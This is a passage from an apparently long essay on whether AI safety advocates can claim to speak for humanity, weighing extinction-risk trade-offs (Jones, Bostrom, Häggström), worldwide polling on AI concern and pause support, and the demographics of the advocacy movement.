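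The American colonists gave the standard reply to virtual representation. In 1765 the British government defended its new stamp tax by saying that Parliament represented the colonists just as it represented the people of Manchester, who also elected no members. Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, answered that an Englishman without a vote paid the same taxes as his neighbour who had one, so Parliament could hardly harm the first without harming the second. A tax on Americans, by contrast, would reduce the taxes the English had to pay. The same doctrine was later used against votes for women. James Mill wrote in 1820 that women did not need the vote because their fathers' or husbands' interests included theirs. William Thompson replied that husbands had legal power over their wives and used it.

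By Dulany's test, AI safety advocates have a good claim to speak for humanity about extinction, which would kill them too, but a weaker one about what to do, because the burden can fall on other people.

### People who would let humanity go

Some people reject the aim of human survival. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström mentions "AI successionists", who favour AI systems replacing the human race. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as our "mind children", who would one day surpass us. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for 2024, has argued that people should prepare for succession by AI rather than resist it. Others want humanity to end for different reasons. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children, for the sake of other species. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, so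 it would be better if people gradually died out.

Most of these writers do not want anybody killed. Benatar thinks death is usually a serious harm to the person who dies, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hopes its members will live long lives. The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes *going* extinct, which may involve terrible suffering, from *being* extinct, when nobody is left to suffer. In a recent exchange with Torres in a bioethics journal, Vilaça (2026) accepts in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* that the subject is worth discussing but warns against Torres's reasoning.

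The survival argument is therefore strong if the shared interest is in not being killed by a superintelligence, but weaker if it is in humans staying in charge forever. The usual definition of existential risk covers both, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration insists on human control, which a successionist might regard as an obstacle to progress. Successionists are probably few, but an advocate who claims to speak for everyone on human control is claiming to speak for them too.

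### Other ways to die

Nearly everyone who wants to survive also risks their life for other things. People smoke, ride motorcycles and join armies. An interest in survival also covers every threat to life, not only AI. In the worst-affected countries, which include Niger and Nigeria, about one child in ten dies before the age of five. A mother there who wants her child to survive may reasonably put mosquito nets and vaccines ahead of AI safety. Someone living under bombardment would probably want a ceasefire first.

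What the mother of a newborn should put first depends partly on how likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. If she believed him, AI would be about as dangerous to her child as all the ordinary causes of early death together. If she thought the chance was one in ten thousand, the danger would be tiny by comparison. Her priorities should also depend on what anyone can do about the danger. A mosquito net costs a few dollars and doctors know that it works, whereas nobody can tell her how much a treaty or a research grant would reduce the risk from AI.

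Arguments about the probability of an AI catastrophe are also arguments about priorities. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the case that AI systems would tend to seek power, and points out that doubts about it make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, warn that a focus on extinction pushes other ethical questions aside.

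Advocates can fairly reply that the 2023 statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI *a* global priority, not the only one, and placed it beside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments can pay for vaccines and AI inspectors at once, but ministers have limited time and money. Advocates who ask for more of either are asking for others to get less, and they cannot infer who that should be from people's shared interest in survival.

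### How much risk is worth taking

Even people who care only about surviving, and who agree on every fact about AI, can disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose a successful superintelligence would cure enough diseases to give everyone 20 more years, and a failed one would kill everyone at once. Anna can expect to live 40 more years without superintelligence and 60 if it succeeds. If *p* is the chance of failure, her expected remaining life with superintelligence is (1 − *p*) × 60 years, which is more than 40 if *p* is below one third. Her nephew Ben can expect 60 more years without it and 80 if it succeeds. Superintelligence raises his expected remaining life only if (1 − *p*) × 80 is more than 60, so *p* must be below one quarter.

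At a 30 percent risk, Anna would gain two years on average and Ben would lose four. An advocate who promised to promote their shared interest in survival would have to side with one of them.

Researchers' estimates fall on both sides of these limits. Anna and Ben would both gain at 10 percent, close to Hubinger's minimum. They would both lose at 50 percent, the estimate of Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They would also lose at 70 percent, which Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly expects within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology. But these results depend heavily on the twenty extra years. If success let Anna live for another 1,400 years, she would gain on average even at 70 percent.

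#### Jones on growth and extinction

Economists have built more careful versions of this calculation. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might cause human extinction. He supposes it raises living standards by 10 percent a year, with a 1 percent chance of extinction each year it runs. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" because he wants to show what the answer depends on.

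Americans' choices about risk and money imply that they value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing about 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the gain from 10 percent growth from AI. As people get richer, though, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. When a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the risk cancels out the gain from growth, and they should switch the AI off.

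How soon they reach that point depends on their risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra money loses its value as someone gets richer. Jones also calculates the highest risk worth accepting in a single gamble at the start, with and without an AI that doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Total extinction risk accepted | Highest one-off risk, ordinary lifespans | Highest one-off risk, doubled lifespans |
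|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At the lowest level of risk aversion, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for becoming 55 times richer. At the next level, they stop using the AI after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer. If the AI carries a 2 percent annual risk, they should never switch it on, because the risk costs 12 percent of a year's consumption and the growth is worth only 10 percent. Longer lives change the answer so much because people are trading life for more life, which does not lose value the way extra money does.

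Jones models a single planner, with one level of risk aversion, who chooses for everybody. Real people differ, and he notes that the poor should be more willing than the rich to gamble on much higher living standards. He also leaves out the possibility that safety research would reduce the risk while people wait. Houlden (2024) added this possibility to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* and, after correcting an error in his code in 2025, reported that a pause is sometimes the best choice.

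#### Bostrom on when to launch

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die if nobody finds a way to stop ageing. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, and that with superintelligence they might stay as healthy as a twenty-year-old is today and live about 1,400 more years. On those figures, launching superintelligence immediately would raise the average life expectancy of people now alive if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97 percent.

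Besides comparing launching now with never launching, Bostrom asks how long to wait, since safety research may reduce the danger. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by five percentage points while 2.5 percent of people die of other causes, so waiting is worth it. After a little over nine years the risk is down to about 19 percent, and another year would remove only about two points. That roughly matches the share of people who would die that year but would otherwise have lived through a successful launch, so on his assumptions it is time to launch. If research removed only 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, it would be better to launch at once, at 50 percent, because people would be dying faster than the risk fell.

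He then adds further considerations, such as a preference for benefits that come sooner, and finds that the best delay is usually a few years or less. In several versions of the analysis, it is best to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause for a few months or years to test it. He does not present this as a policy recommendation. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people already alive, and he says in the version posted online that other important factors would matter to an overall judgement.

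The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the paper reckless. He objects that Bostrom measures how much life people would gain and largely ignores what they prefer. Häggström thinks most ordinary people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to a thousand, and would think it mad to be asked. He also notes that the paper contains nothing about consent, and thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. The surgery comparison somewhat supports him, because surgeons ask for the patient's consent.

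Bostrom anticipates part of this objection. He accepts that many people would refuse to toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and his later calculations account for this caution using a value from research on health choices. The same adjustment would lower Anna's limit from 33 to about 26 percent and Ben's from 25 to about 19, still far above 1 percent. If Häggström is right about ordinary people, they either care about something other than their own years of life, such as their children or the continuation of humanity, or doubt that anyone can deliver the thousand years.

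Some people do state how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls his limit his "Faust parameter" and sets it at 2 percent, meaning he would not stop AI development to avoid a smaller chance of extinction. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 of them.

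Governments' limits probably differ as well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to pause. In the model, the level of danger at which each state does better by pausing depends partly on how far ahead or behind it is in AI. Citizens of the two states might have the same interest in survival while one government wants to pause and the other doesn't.

### Who pays for a pause

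Any remedy also brings burdens, which fall unequally on people who share an interest in avoiding extinction. The signatories of the 1955 manifesto on nuclear weapons agreed that everyone was in peril, but recorded their differences about disarmament in footnotes. Patients waiting for a cure would lose most from a long pause, and Bostrom argues more generally that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. People in poor countries can expect fewer remaining years on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

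This is an uncomfortable argument for a movement with many members in one of the wealthiest places on Earth. But it assumes that the cures would reach the poor. Effective combination treatment for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, but most Africans who needed it waited until well into the following decade or died first. If Anna had only an even chance of getting her extra twenty years, her expected life after a successful launch would be 50 years instead of 60, and her limit would fall from a third to a fifth. Bostrom's paper does not address which countries would benefit most. A pause would also help some people with little money, such as translators whose work AI systems are taking over.

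The claim that advocates promote people's survival has a further weakness, which is that a remedy can fail. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause might backfire:

- If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more.
- Research may move to secret programmes or to countries that take fewer precautions.
- Computer chips may keep improving in the meantime, so that progress is sudden and more dangerous when the pause ends.
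- Governments may build an apparatus of control to enforce the pause and then keep it.

He accepts that calls for a pause might also do some good, for instance by attracting money to safety research. Advocates have answers to some of these points, and a well-enforced international agreement would avoid several of them. But sharing everyone's interest in survival does not make advocates good judges of whether a particular treaty would work.

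### People who do not exist yet

Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. Future people are perhaps the best case for virtual representation, because no other kind is possible for them. If they matter, they might matter a great deal. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent, because the survivors of the second could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Häggström gives the example of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. This amounts to 8,000 expected deaths if we count only the eight billion people now alive, and ten billion if we count the ten million billion people who might one day live on Earth, an estimate he takes from Bostrom's earlier work.

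Some philosophers reject this sum because they think someone who is never born loses nothing. On that view, extinction would be terrible only because it would kill or harm people who exist. Advocates do not have to settle this. Häggström, who has some sympathy for counting future people, now thinks that arguing about them is an impractical detour when AI may kill people already alive.

The interests of future people, however, are a reason for more caution than the living might choose for their own sake. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, but admits that many people would think the first is worse. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people should accept even more. They would be risking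 the existence of later generations to save their own lives, much as Parliament could lower English taxes by taxing Americans.

Still, caring about the future does not always favour caution. In Jones's calculations, putting more weight on the future pushes the acceptable risk down towards zero if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the same extra weight raises the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because later generations would live longer too. Someone who wants to launch superintelligence soon can therefore claim to speak for future people as easily as someone who wants to ban it, and successionists might add that the future people who matter will be machines. Future people cannot object to such claims as the colonists objected to Parliament's, so advocates should claim very little on their behalf beyond an interest in inheriting a world where people can live. Wales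 has gone a little further by appointing a commissioner for future generations, who at least holds a public office and must account for their work.

### What the interest allows advocates to say

Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky both appeal to people's interest in staying alive. Bostrom concludes that superintelligence should probably come fairly soon, while Yudkowsky wants governments to ban it worldwide. If promoting a shared interest were enough to make someone a spokesman for everyone who shares it, both men would speak for humanity, and humanity would be demanding opposite things. The third step of the argument is therefore false. A shared interest can support a claim about what would be bad for people, but it isn't enough to decide between two people who offer to protect it in different ways.

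Medicine has a rule that fits the advocates' position fairly well. A doctor may operate on an unconscious stranger without asking, because almost everybody would want her to. Once he wakes up, she has to ask, and he may refuse an operation she is certain he needs. Similarly, an advocate may presume that people do not want to die and may say so to a company or a minister without polling them. This entitles her to demand evidence that a new system will not kill them, and to object when somebody exposes them to a serious risk without asking. Häggström opens his paper with a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge but asks his passengers first.

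The differences between Anna and Ben strengthen this objection, because they mean no single level of risk is acceptable to everybody. A company that accepts a 10 percent risk is deciding for people whose limit is 2 percent, and an advocate who insists on zero is deciding for people who would accept more. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's individual consent will not work, since giving each person a veto would prohibit nearly every large project. He wants a collective decision instead, with elections in which AI is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it.

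Until something like that happens, an advocate can say on other people's behalf that they would rather live and that nobody has asked them about the risk. She has to argue in her own name for anything that depends on how they would weigh that risk against other dangers or possible gains. If she wants to ban superintelligence for thirty years, a seventy-year-old man with heart disease will probably disagree, even if she has persuaded his granddaughter.

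## What people around the world think of AI risk

In recent years, pollsters have asked more than 200,000 people versions of the question of how they weigh AI against their other worries. The answers do not amount to a mandate. Someone who tells an interviewer that AI worries her has not asked anyone to act for her, and she cannot take her answer back when a campaigner quotes it. Journalists sometimes treat poll results as a mandate anyway. The New Times, in *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, reported "a public mandate for national and international AI regulation" because 70 percent of respondents in 47 countries thought regulation was needed. That figure suggests that regulating AI would please most people, but the respondents did not give anyone permission to speak for them.

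A survey can test whether an advocate has described people's views correctly, but it matters what the pollster measured. Suppose a pollster rings a nurse in Leeds and asks how worried she is about AI, and she says "very". This measures her *concern*. If he had first asked what worried her, she might have talked about her rent and the waiting list for her mother's hip operation. Whether she mentions AI unprompted is a measure of its *salience*. If he asks her to put ten problems in order, he learns her *ranking*, and AI might come sixth. She may still say she supports a law against building superintelligence, which is *policy support*. All four answers could be sincere. The extinction statement of May 2023 was about a "global priority", which is a matter of ranking, so a poll showing that people are worried does little to support it.

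### How concerned people are

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* provides some of the best evidence on concern about AI. Between January and April 2025, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries, by telephone in most of the rich ones and face to face in ten others, including India, Kenya and Nigeria. It asked 5,023 Americans the same questions in June. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were more excited than concerned.

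In a Pew survey about AI in daily life, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned, compared with only 16 percent in South Korea. No more than three in ten adults in any country were mainly excited. The question did not mention catastrophe, so people who said they were concerned may have been thinking of jobs or schoolwork.

Concern has grown in some rich countries since then. The share of Americans who are mainly concerned about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI*. In Australia, 64 percent now think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, up 12 points from 2024, according to the Lowy Institute's *Artificial intelligence*. But in many of the roughly 30 countries covered by the polling company Ipsos's annual AI Monitor, the share of people who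 think AI products do more good than harm rose between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

Small differences in what a survey asks can change the impression it gives. Gallup and Bentley University also surveyed Americans in 2026 and found that 52 percent thought AI does equal amounts of harm and good, while only 9 percent thought it does more good. An advocate could quote Pew to show that most Americans are worried, and an AI company could quote Gallup to show that most take a balanced view. The two results are compatible because Pew asked how people feel and Gallup asked what they think AI does, and someone who thinks AI does as much good as harm can still worry about the harm.

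### Richer and poorer countries

People in richer countries have generally heard more about AI. Around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States told Pew that they had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 14 percent in India and 12 percent in Kenya. In the median country, 14 percent had heard nothing.

People in richer countries also tend to be more pessimistic about AI. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First. Americans and Canadians were most likely to think AI would make society worse, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were most likely to think it would make society better, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. The University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG found a similar pattern in trust when they surveyed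 over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In emerging economies, 57 percent of respondents were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies.

The contrast is not clear-cut. Brazilians were among the most concerned people in Pew's survey and among the most hopeful in Public First's. They may well be both, if they expect AI to make the country richer but fear what it will do to their own work. An older and much larger survey found nearly the opposite of Public First's pattern. In 2021, interviewers for the World Risk Poll, which Gallup carries out for the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, asked 125,000 people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. The foundation's *Global Divide in AI Perceptions* reports that 39 percent expected it mostly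 to help and 28 percent mostly to harm, and that distrust was concentrated in low-income regions.

One reason for the difference may be timing, since the 2021 interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT. Another may be that "poorer" covers different countries in different surveys. Public First's emerging economies, such as Brazil, India, Nigeria and Vietnam, are all middle-income countries by the World Bank's definition, and so are the poorest countries in Pew's survey, but the World Risk Poll also covered some of the world's poorest countries. People in Lagos could look forward to AI while people in Niamey expect to lose from it, but nobody can tell from these surveys.

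Most people in Pew's survey trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, including 89 percent in India and 74 percent in Indonesia, though only 22 percent did in Greece. Fewer trusted the United States (a median of 37 percent) or China (27 percent), whose agreement any treaty on superintelligence would need. The median for the European Union, which has less of the technology, was 53 percent. These results are moderately encouraging for advocates, who mostly ask governments to act, but less so for a ban that the United States and China would enforce on everyone else's behalf.

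### Whom the surveys miss

Neither Pew nor Public First polled China, which has about a sixth of the world's people. The World Risk Poll did, but it used a different method there than in other countries. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026), interviewers for the 2025 wave visited households in 93 countries and telephoned people in 46. In China, Gallup used commercial web panels that people had volunteered to join, and set quotas by age, gender, region and education. Quotas can make a sample match the population on those traits, but people who join web panels may still think differently from those who don't.

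Most of Africa is missing too. Pew surveyed three of the continent's 54 countries, and Public First surveyed two. The World Risk Poll reaches many more, and Gallup translates its questionnaire into over 130 languages, but interviewers skip places that are too dangerous or can be reached only on foot, by animal or in a small boat. Gallup also leaves out people in barracks, dormitories and similar quarters. People in war zones, who perhaps have the best reason to put another danger ahead of AI, are therefore among the least likely to be asked.

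About a quarter of the world's people are offline, and online surveys miss all of them. Ipsos questions people online and cautions that in several poorer countries its respondents are more urban, more educated and better off than the population. The Melbourne study also relied on online panels. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reported that 66 percent of respondents intentionally used AI regularly, although about half did not feel they understood it. This is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that most Indians and Kenyans had not heard much about AI. The most likely explanation is that the study reached the Indians and Kenyans who had, and their hopes for AI may not be representative of their countries.

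The Collective Intelligence Project tries to include more countries through its Global Dialogues, in which about a thousand people from dozens of countries answer questions online and react to one another's answers. Participants can explain themselves in their own words, which a telephone poll rarely allows. But most of these countries have only a handful of participants, and people without internet access are left out.

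### Where AI comes among other worries

Public First's survey is the most favourable to the advocates on how people rank AI against other concerns. Just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between the great powers. Many described an AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety, so this fear is not confined to California. But the total does not separate respondents who chose AI because they expected to lose their jobs from those who feared extinction, and nearly two thirds did not choose AI at all.

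Americans seem to worry most about the more ordinary dangers of AI. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) includes a May 2026 survey of 1,048 American adults, who were more worried about misinformation, jobs and privacy than about risks to civilisation. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, polled Americans on the extinction statement, and nearly six in ten agreed with it. But when the group asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, only 4 percent chose AI, while 42 percent chose nuclear war and 27 percent climate change. People can easily agree that something should be a global priority when they don't have to choose between priorities. The Rethink Priorities polls are three years old, which is a long time in this field, and the 4 percent has quite possibly risen since.

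Salience is harder to measure worldwide. The nearest thing to a global survey of what people fear is the World Risk Poll, whose latest wave covers 143,459 people in 140 countries. The Lloyd's Register Foundation report *The Quiet Hazards* (2026) covers ten everyday hazards, and AI is not one of them. Each of the ten worries at least half of the world's adults. Traffic accidents come first, followed by long droughts and heatwaves, which worry 71 percent. In the two years before the interview, 13 percent of adults had suffered serious harm from their drinking water, and half of adults in Chad had suffered it from severe weather. A campaigner who asks Chadians to put superintelligence first is asking many of them to rank it above a hazard that has already harmed them.

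Agreement also doesn't always lead people to act. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act on each. On an index where environmental harms scored 100 and job losses 58, human extinction came last with 14. An advocate might plausibly reply that people feel helpless about extinction but not about a nearby data centre, in which case the low score would reflect doubt about what they can achieve rather than indifference.

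### Support for regulation, pauses and bans

Regulation is popular nearly everywhere that pollsters have asked about it. Besides the 70 percent in the Melbourne study, 80 percent of Americans told Gallup in 2025 that they wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. That result is more informative than most because the question included a drawback of regulation. In figures collected by Stanford HAI, 41 percent of Americans expected federal rules on AI not to go far enough, and 27 percent expected them to go too far.

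Questions about pauses and bans on superintelligence come almost entirely from the United States and Britain, and campaign groups have paid for many of them:

- The Future of Life Institute questioned 2,000 Americans for the poll it released with its superintelligence statement. The 64 percent who opposed developing the technology for now include people who never want it developed.
- YouGov polled about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025 and found 60 percent in favour of outlawing AI that is smarter than humans.
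- Rethink Priorities, which supports work on AI risk but did not commission its poll for a campaign, found in 2023 that 51 percent of Americans supported a pause on some AI research and 25 percent opposed one. YouGov's own polls that spring had put support at around 60 percent, and Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference.

Campaign funding does not make a poll wrong. YouGov uses the same panel for ControlAI as for newspapers, and campaign-funded polls find majorities close to those in other polls. But sponsors choose the questions and the headline number. Which number they pick can matter a lot. Max Tegmark announced that 95 percent of Americans oppose a race to superintelligence, while his own institute's main figure was 64 percent.

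Campaigners' polls do not always produce more alarming results than independent ones. In 2026, the Lowy Institute, an independent think tank, found that 64 percent of Australians thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34 percent thought the reverse, leaving almost nobody in between. Earlier that year, Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) put the first group at 46 percent. Part of the 18-point gap may be a real change in opinion, but the more likely cause is that the campaign let people answer that risks and benefits were about equal. Many Australians who would choose "risks" if pressed seem to have no strong view. The campaign nevertheless claims in its summary that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, a few lines before giving the 46 percent figure.

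Most respondents have thought very little about superintelligence, which also weakens the case these polls make for a ban. Pollsters usually have to explain it in a sentence or two before asking people's opinion. The case is weaker still because people hold other views that conflict with a pause. In June 2026, 43 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 22 percent thought it was not too important or not important at all. Some of the 43 percent probably also want development to slow down. They might want a pause that also binds China, or they might abandon the pause if China refused. In the second case, an advocate who quoted only their support for slowing down would misrepresent them.

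### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

AI ethics critics also worry that headlines about extinction make people care less about discrimination, disinformation and other harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people.

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They assigned people to one of four groups. One group saw five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second saw five about its immediate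 harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines came from real articles, and the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms, how likely these harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points on each scale. "Uncertain" marks results that were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

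| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 (uncertain) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 (uncertain) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 (uncertain) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 (uncertain) | +0.07 (uncertain) |
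| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 (uncertain) | +0.11 (uncertain) |

Reading headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm also showed an increase, one of them clearly, whereas the critics' suspicion implies that these ratings should have fallen. The exception was a drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The drop did not reappear in June, but half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so the June experiment does not rule out that British readers react differently.

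People in all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to, but they rated both as about equally grave if they happened. This may help explain why extinction ranks low in other surveys. Many people appear to think it would be terrible but doubt it will happen, so they disagree with the advocates about probability rather than values.

The experiments cannot settle the critics' larger complaint. Participants saw a handful of headlines once and answered straight afterwards, whereas newspapers have been running such stories for years. More importantly, a person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about biased hiring software, but a regulator that moves ten of its thirty inspectors to frontier models has ten fewer for hiring software. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise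 treats the result as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented social and environmental harms harder to see. Testing that argument would require studying budgets and officials' diaries rather than surveying the public.

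### Which of the advocates' positions people share

Advocates can fairly claim that most people want governments to regulate AI. Overall, a majority of people surveyed across the Melbourne study's 47 countries want this, and a large majority of Americans want it even if it slows progress. Advocates can also claim that losing control of AI is a common fear in rich and middle-income countries, though people there usually worry about jobs and privacy too.

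The evidence on superintelligence itself is narrower. Polls so far show that majorities in the United States and Britain favour holding it back, but nobody has shown that they would keep that view after hearing what they might lose under a ban. The superintelligence statement would allow development to go ahead with "strong public buy-in". The polls are stronger evidence that this buy-in is missing in the United States, where 64 percent want to wait or stop. A company that wants to build superintelligence there cannot claim public support, whether or not the public has thought hard enough to endorse a prohibition.

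Few people put the risk of extinction from AI ahead of the world's other problems. People agree that it should be a priority when asked about it alone, but not when they have to choose between it and other problems. An advocate who thinks they are mistaken about the odds can argue with them, but she would be wrong to say that they rank extinction first.

Anthony Aguirre claimed that his institute had asked humanity, but the data needed to support this do not exist. The polls on bans leave out China, India and all of Africa. An organisation that can afford to poll 2,000 Americans could pay for interviews in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and the Congo, held in people's homes and in their own languages, with a question that mentions both the danger of AI and the medicines a ban could delay, though the results might not support the organisation's position.

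## Whether it matters that the advocates are unlike most people

Few people think extinction by AI is the world's most important problem, and those who do are unusual in other ways too. Many are young men from rich countries who went to famous universities. Critics suspect that their backgrounds partly explain their priorities. Even if that is true, the advocates could still be right about what matters.

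*Descriptive representation* is representation by people who resemble those they represent in background or experience. A parliament that is half women represents women descriptively, regardless of what it does about their pay. Many theorists have thought that only a representative's actions should count, and no one thinks that looking after toddlers' interests requires having toddlers in parliament.

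### When likeness helps

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge defended descriptive representation, but only for some situations. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, answered her own question with a "contingent yes" and named four conditions that favour it:

- Members of a group distrust outsiders, so they talk more openly to one of their own.
- The group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that its members have not yet worked out what they want on an issue and no party has taken it up.
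- Others have kept the group out of power for so long that people doubt its ability to rule.
- The group's members see the government as having little legitimacy.

She thinks likeness leads to better decisions under the first two conditions. Under the other two, it changes how people see the group, or how attached the group feels to the political system.

A good example of an uncrystallised interest arose in the United States Senate in 1993, when senators considered renewing a design patent for the United Daughters of the Confederacy, whose emblem included the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, objected and lost by 52 votes to 48. She then spoke at length about what the flag meant to the descendants of slaves, and the Senate reversed itself by 75 to 25. Hardly any voters had chosen a senator based on views about flag patents, so the outcome depended on whether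 a senator saw the problem.

In *Should Workers Represent Workers?*, Mansbridge (2015) warns that a legislator's likeness to citizens can also draw their attention to her background and away from her ability and desire to pass good policies.

Mansbridge was writing about disadvantaged groups and elected legislatures, and the advocates hold no seats, but two of her conditions fit AI rather well. Most people have barely thought about superintelligence, so their interests in how governments handle it are highly uncrystallised. Some people also distrust the advocates. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that a solution made without "brown people" would not benefit him, and asked, "how do you know how I feel?"

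### Who the advocates are

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety advocates, but researchers have counted effective altruists more carefully, and the two groups overlap. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* reports that 34 percent of respondents lived in the United States, 14 percent in Britain and 32 percent elsewhere in Europe. Only about 7 percent lived in low- and middle-income countries, where more than four fifths of the world's people live. More respondents lived in London than in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had 6 percent of them, and most lived outside the big hubs.

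Two of the best-known AI safety advocacy organisations are in the Bay Area, but ControlAI is in London, the French Center for AI Safety is in Paris and PauseAI began in the Netherlands. Critics therefore have a stronger case for calling the movement Western than for calling it Californian.

Of the 2,078 people who answered the 2024 survey, 69 percent were men and 75 percent were white. Their median age was 31. Nearly 80 percent of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 200. Seventy percent placed themselves on the political left and fewer than 5 percent on the right. The survey had no question about religion, but in 2019 Rethink Charity found that 86 percent were agnostic, atheist or non-religious. The 2024 results do not include incomes either, so whether the movement is wealthy can only be inferred from degrees and addresses.

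These figures describe effective altruists, many of whom care more about malaria or farm animals than about AI. In Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, at least half of the respondents wanted significant resources for each cause listed, including mental health and climate change. Most people who have signed the open letters are not effective altruists.

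Technical safety researchers are a narrower group. About 125 of them answered a questionnaire posted on two web forums in 2024. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, most respondents were under 30, and four called themselves conservative.

Much of this imbalance comes from computing. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 85 percent of the general sample of AI researchers were men, and only one person out of about 540 lived in Africa.

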